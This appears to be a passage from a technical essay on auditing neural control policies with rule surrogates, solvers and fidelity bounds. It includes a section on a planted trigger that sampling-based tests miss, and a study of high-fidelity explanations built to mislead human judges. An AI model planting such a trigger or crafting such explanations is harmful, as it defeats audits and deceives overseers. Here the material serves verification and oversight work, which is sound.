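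Solvers can also answer questions that leave some inputs open. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that does this for decision trees. In its example, a tree predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room's temperature and the warmth added by a heater. Given only that the room is at −10 °C, the tool can report that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. An auditor could likewise ask what else must be true for the robot to turn away from a charger when its battery is low. State and colleagues stress that when the tree is a surrogate for another model, conclusions about that model depend on the tree's fidelity.

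### What carries over

If the solver finds a bad state, the auditor can run the network there. If the network turns right in state 110100, the rules were wrong about the network. If it drives forward, the auditor has found a real fault. But if the solver proves that the rules have no bad state, the auditor has no such state to test on the network.

An auditor can conclude that a property proved of the rules holds for the network only where the two are known to agree. The proof adds nothing in states the auditor has tested, because the network's action there is already known, and it is only a prediction about the network in all other states. According to *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a property transfers fully only if the surrogate matches the teacher on every input in some domain and someone checks the property of the surrogate on every input in that domain.

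A weaker conclusion carries over on average. In a randomly drawn state, the network can take a forbidden action only if the rules take it too or the two disagree, so

P(network takes it) ≤ P(rules take it) + disagreement rate

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) use similar reasoning to put an upper bound on a network's error rate. They add a surrogate's error rate to the rate at which it disagrees with the network. An auditor can measure the disagreement without knowing the correct answers.

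Suppose the rules never drive into a wall, and they agree with the network in all 3,000 independent test states. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the network drives into a wall in at most about 0.1% of states from the same distribution. Testing the network for this one fault in the same 3,000 states would have given the same figure without any rules. But the disagreement test also covers every other question about single actions, including ones raised later.

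Questions about whole runs are harder. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained teams of simulated drones to find three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. They copied each drone's network into a decision tree of about 1,800 splits, which matched the network in 97.9% of held-out cases for teams of five. They then used a model checker, which calculates probabilities over all possible runs of a system, to test 18 properties of a model built from the trees. Sixteen held, including all five safety properties.

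The researchers also ran the original networks 10,000 times:

| Outcome within 200 steps | Model built from the trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| All three targets found | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The collision rates are close, but no proof guarantees this. Farooq and Iqbal's general bound adds the disagreement rate for each of the 200 steps to the model's collision rate, which gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here. They say the rates are close because only 7% of the disagreements were in states where another drone was within two cells.

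The evidence about the networks' safety comes from the 10,000 runs, which the auditor could have done without the trees. The model relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal put the resulting worst-case error at 1.68 percentage points and say the total stays well below the 1% safety limit, which can't be right because the error alone exceeds that limit. Their results also assume random starting positions, so they don't cover a launch from one crowded corner.

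### A trigger that sampling misses

Suppose a network reads forty binary sensors and behaves well unless 20 particular bits have particular values. In that case it drives forward whatever is in front of it. A uniformly random input has those values with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The chance that 100,000 random inputs include at least one such case is

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^100,000 ≈ 9%

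For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 3.1 million inputs.

Rules trained and tested on the 100,000 inputs could therefore have perfect accuracy. A solver would verify that the rules never drive into a wall, but the network would still drive forward in all 1,048,576 states that match the trigger.

The rule language can describe the trigger exactly, using a single rule with 20 fixed bits and 20 wildcards. But nothing in training favors that rule unless the training data include an example of the trigger. Even one example might not be enough, because UCS gives less weight to rules with few matches and compaction tends to delete them.

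Real inputs are rarely uniform, so an accidental trigger could be much more common than one in a million if its bits tend to occur together. If someone planted the trigger, they could keep it out of every test and use it later, and an auditor could then learn nothing about the risk from a sample of ordinary behaviour.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She writes that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust either the explanation or the original model.

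She adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations.

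COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet an interpretable list of three rules about age, sex and past offences is about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version of her proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

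Her argument is strong when the person who wants the explanation also chooses the model. An outside auditor often cannot choose the model, because the network is already in use and belongs to someone else. Even a set of rules that matched the network perfectly would be useful to that auditor, who could read the rules.

The argument also depends on interpretable models performing well, and the evidence on that is mixed. On all seven datasets tested in *XNNTab* (2025), ordinary decision trees scored below XGBoost, a method that combines many trees. The gaps ranged from 1.5 to 19 points out of 100. XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to be interpretable, beat XGBoost on one dataset and came within about two points on five others. Training time can also be a drawback. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those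 that explicitly optimise for sparse models take significantly longer to train.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) updates the case for interpretable models and is more specific about when to prefer them. For applications such as predicting reoffending, it recommends them when outcomes are noisy and interpretable models have done well on similar problems. Control policies don't clearly meet those conditions. On LunarLander, for instance, even Garrido-Merchán's best rule list scored much lower than the network.

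Some philosophers argue that an inexact explanation can still be a good one. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely use idealisations, deliberate distortions that make a theory or model easier to work with, and tries to distinguish these from deceptive explanations. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation that lets people track a system's behaviour can help them judge whether a decision is justified, even if the explanation doesn't mirror the system's internal logic.

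*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with help from an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its answer. They followed its correct answers more often and overruled more of its mistakes.

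These replies show that an approximate explanation can be useful, but not that it is suitable for certifying that something never happens. A radiologist can compare the highlighted area with the X-ray, but an auditor who reads that the robot never drives into a wall has nothing similar to check. The rare cases that an idealisation drops may also be the ones the auditor is asking about. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, a phrase that describes a ternary surrogate well.

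### Accurate rules that misled people

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that people can draw the wrong conclusion from rules that match a model almost perfectly. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict who would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

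The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two facts. This model was itself a set of readable rules, so they could show it to people directly. They also fitted three other sets of rules to its predictions as explanations, controlling which of the four facts each set could mention. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one of the three explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

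| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with all four facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the two court-history facts | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students judged the same model, and the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations. The rules could leave out race and gender because other facts in the records were enough to closely reproduce the model's predictions. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can omit an input the model uses and still have perfect fidelity. If two inputs are always equal in the data, the model can use one and the explanation the other, and their predictions on that data can still all match.

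The groups had only about ten people each, and the researchers had deliberately searched for misleading rules. The experiment therefore shows that high-fidelity rules can still mislead people, but not how often rules from ordinary training would. Six other students could explore several explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. No later study seems to have repeated the design with a policy.

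If the robot always carried a load when its battery was low in the recorded runs, a rule could refer to either fact and fit those runs equally well. An auditor can test which of the two changes the frozen network's action by running the network on 000010 (low battery, no load) and 000001 (load, charged battery).

Better measures won't necessarily expose a bad explanation either. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations and checked whether six quality measures detected it. Two established kinds of measure failed, and one of them gave the damaged version a better score. Their own measure rebuilds the model's predictions from the explanation alone and compares them with the model's own on unseen data. This is easy with ternary rules because anyone can run them.

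### Four ways to close the gap

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the rules | Every proof about the rules applies to the machine's choices | Any return the rules lose |
| Let the network act only where the rules agree | The machine never takes an action the rules wouldn't, except in the fallback | Frequent fallbacks, and a fallback that needs its own checks |
| Search for disagreements and retrain | Agreement in the states tested since the last change | Many queries, with no guarantee elsewhere |
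| Verify agreement formally | Agreement on every input in the chosen domain | Computing time that can grow exponentially |

Rudin's solution is to deploy the rules instead of the network, which is the simplest option if the rules perform well enough. The auditor still has to check the program that turns sensor data into bits.

If the network acts only where it agrees with the rules, and a fallback takes over elsewhere, the network can block the rules' actions but can't improve on them, because wherever the two agree the machine does what it would do with the rules alone. With a 1% disagreement rate and 10,000 steps a day, the fallback would take over about 100 times a day. A looser arrangement lets the network act unless its action breaks a specific safety rule, such as "don't drive forward if the wall bit is 1". This keeps more of the network's skill and doesn't need a surrogate, but it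 guarantees only that the machine follows that rule.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes another hybrid, by Wang and Lin, in which rules handle some inputs and the black box handles the rest. The guarantee covers only the inputs that the rules handle, and the designers can measure what share of all inputs that is.

Searching for disagreements improves the rules and gives the auditor concrete cases to study. But retraining the rules can make them disagree with the network in states where they used to agree, so the auditor has to repeat the old tests. Measuring fidelity still requires fresh states.

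Formal verification is the only one of the four that can prove agreement while leaving the network in full control. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) shows how to use a solver to search for an input on which two networks' highest-scoring outputs differ. An auditor could replace one of the networks with the rules' vote and add each disagreement the solver finds to the training data. If the solver eventually proves that none remain, every proof about the rules also holds for the network.

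Checking whether a set of rules holds for a network can be very slow. Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that this problem is co-NP-complete, even for networks with the common ReLU units, which pass on only positive sums. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists.

An auditor may not need a solver to check a small network that reads bits directly. A network with forty input bits, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs takes about 14,000 arithmetic operations per input. Running all 1.1 trillion possible inputs would take about half an hour at ten trillion operations a second, and would be certain to find the 20-bit trigger. With sixty input bits, the same check would take about 60 years. If the network reads images or continuous measurements, many different inputs share each bit string,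 so checking every bit string would not fully check the network.

An auditor with one specific concern can also skip the surrogate and use a solver to check the network directly. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a lunar lander close to the ground ever pushes itself downward. Checking one such property is usually easier than proving that the rules and the network agree everywhere. The auditor can still use the rules to find properties to check.

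### What to put in the audit file

Someone else should be able to repeat the audit and see which claims are about the rules and which are about the network. For the robot, the file could contain:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| State distribution | Which policy controlled the runs, how they started, how later steps were weighted, and which runs were for training, validation or testing |
| Encoding | The program that produces the bits, its thresholds, the impossible bit strings, and its error rate against human labels |
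| Uncovered states | The regions no rule matches, how often the robot meets them, and what it does there |
| Disagreements | Each input, both actions, and whether a random test, a targeted search or a solver found it |
| Vote rule | The formula, the exponent, how copies count, the tie-breaking order and the numerical precision |
| Versions | Digital fingerprints of the network, the rules with their statistics, the encoding program and the solver |

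The state distribution needs particular care because the distribution used to measure fidelity may differ from the one used to fit the surrogate, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) notes. Numerical precision also matters because solvers usually work with exact fractions, while the deployed program rounds its numbers, and rounding could reverse a close vote.

The file should also list every question the auditor asked, with separate answers for the rules and the network. For the opening example, the auditor might record that the rules drive forward with a wall ahead only in readings 110100 and 110110, and that the network was run on all 32 readings with a wall and never did so.
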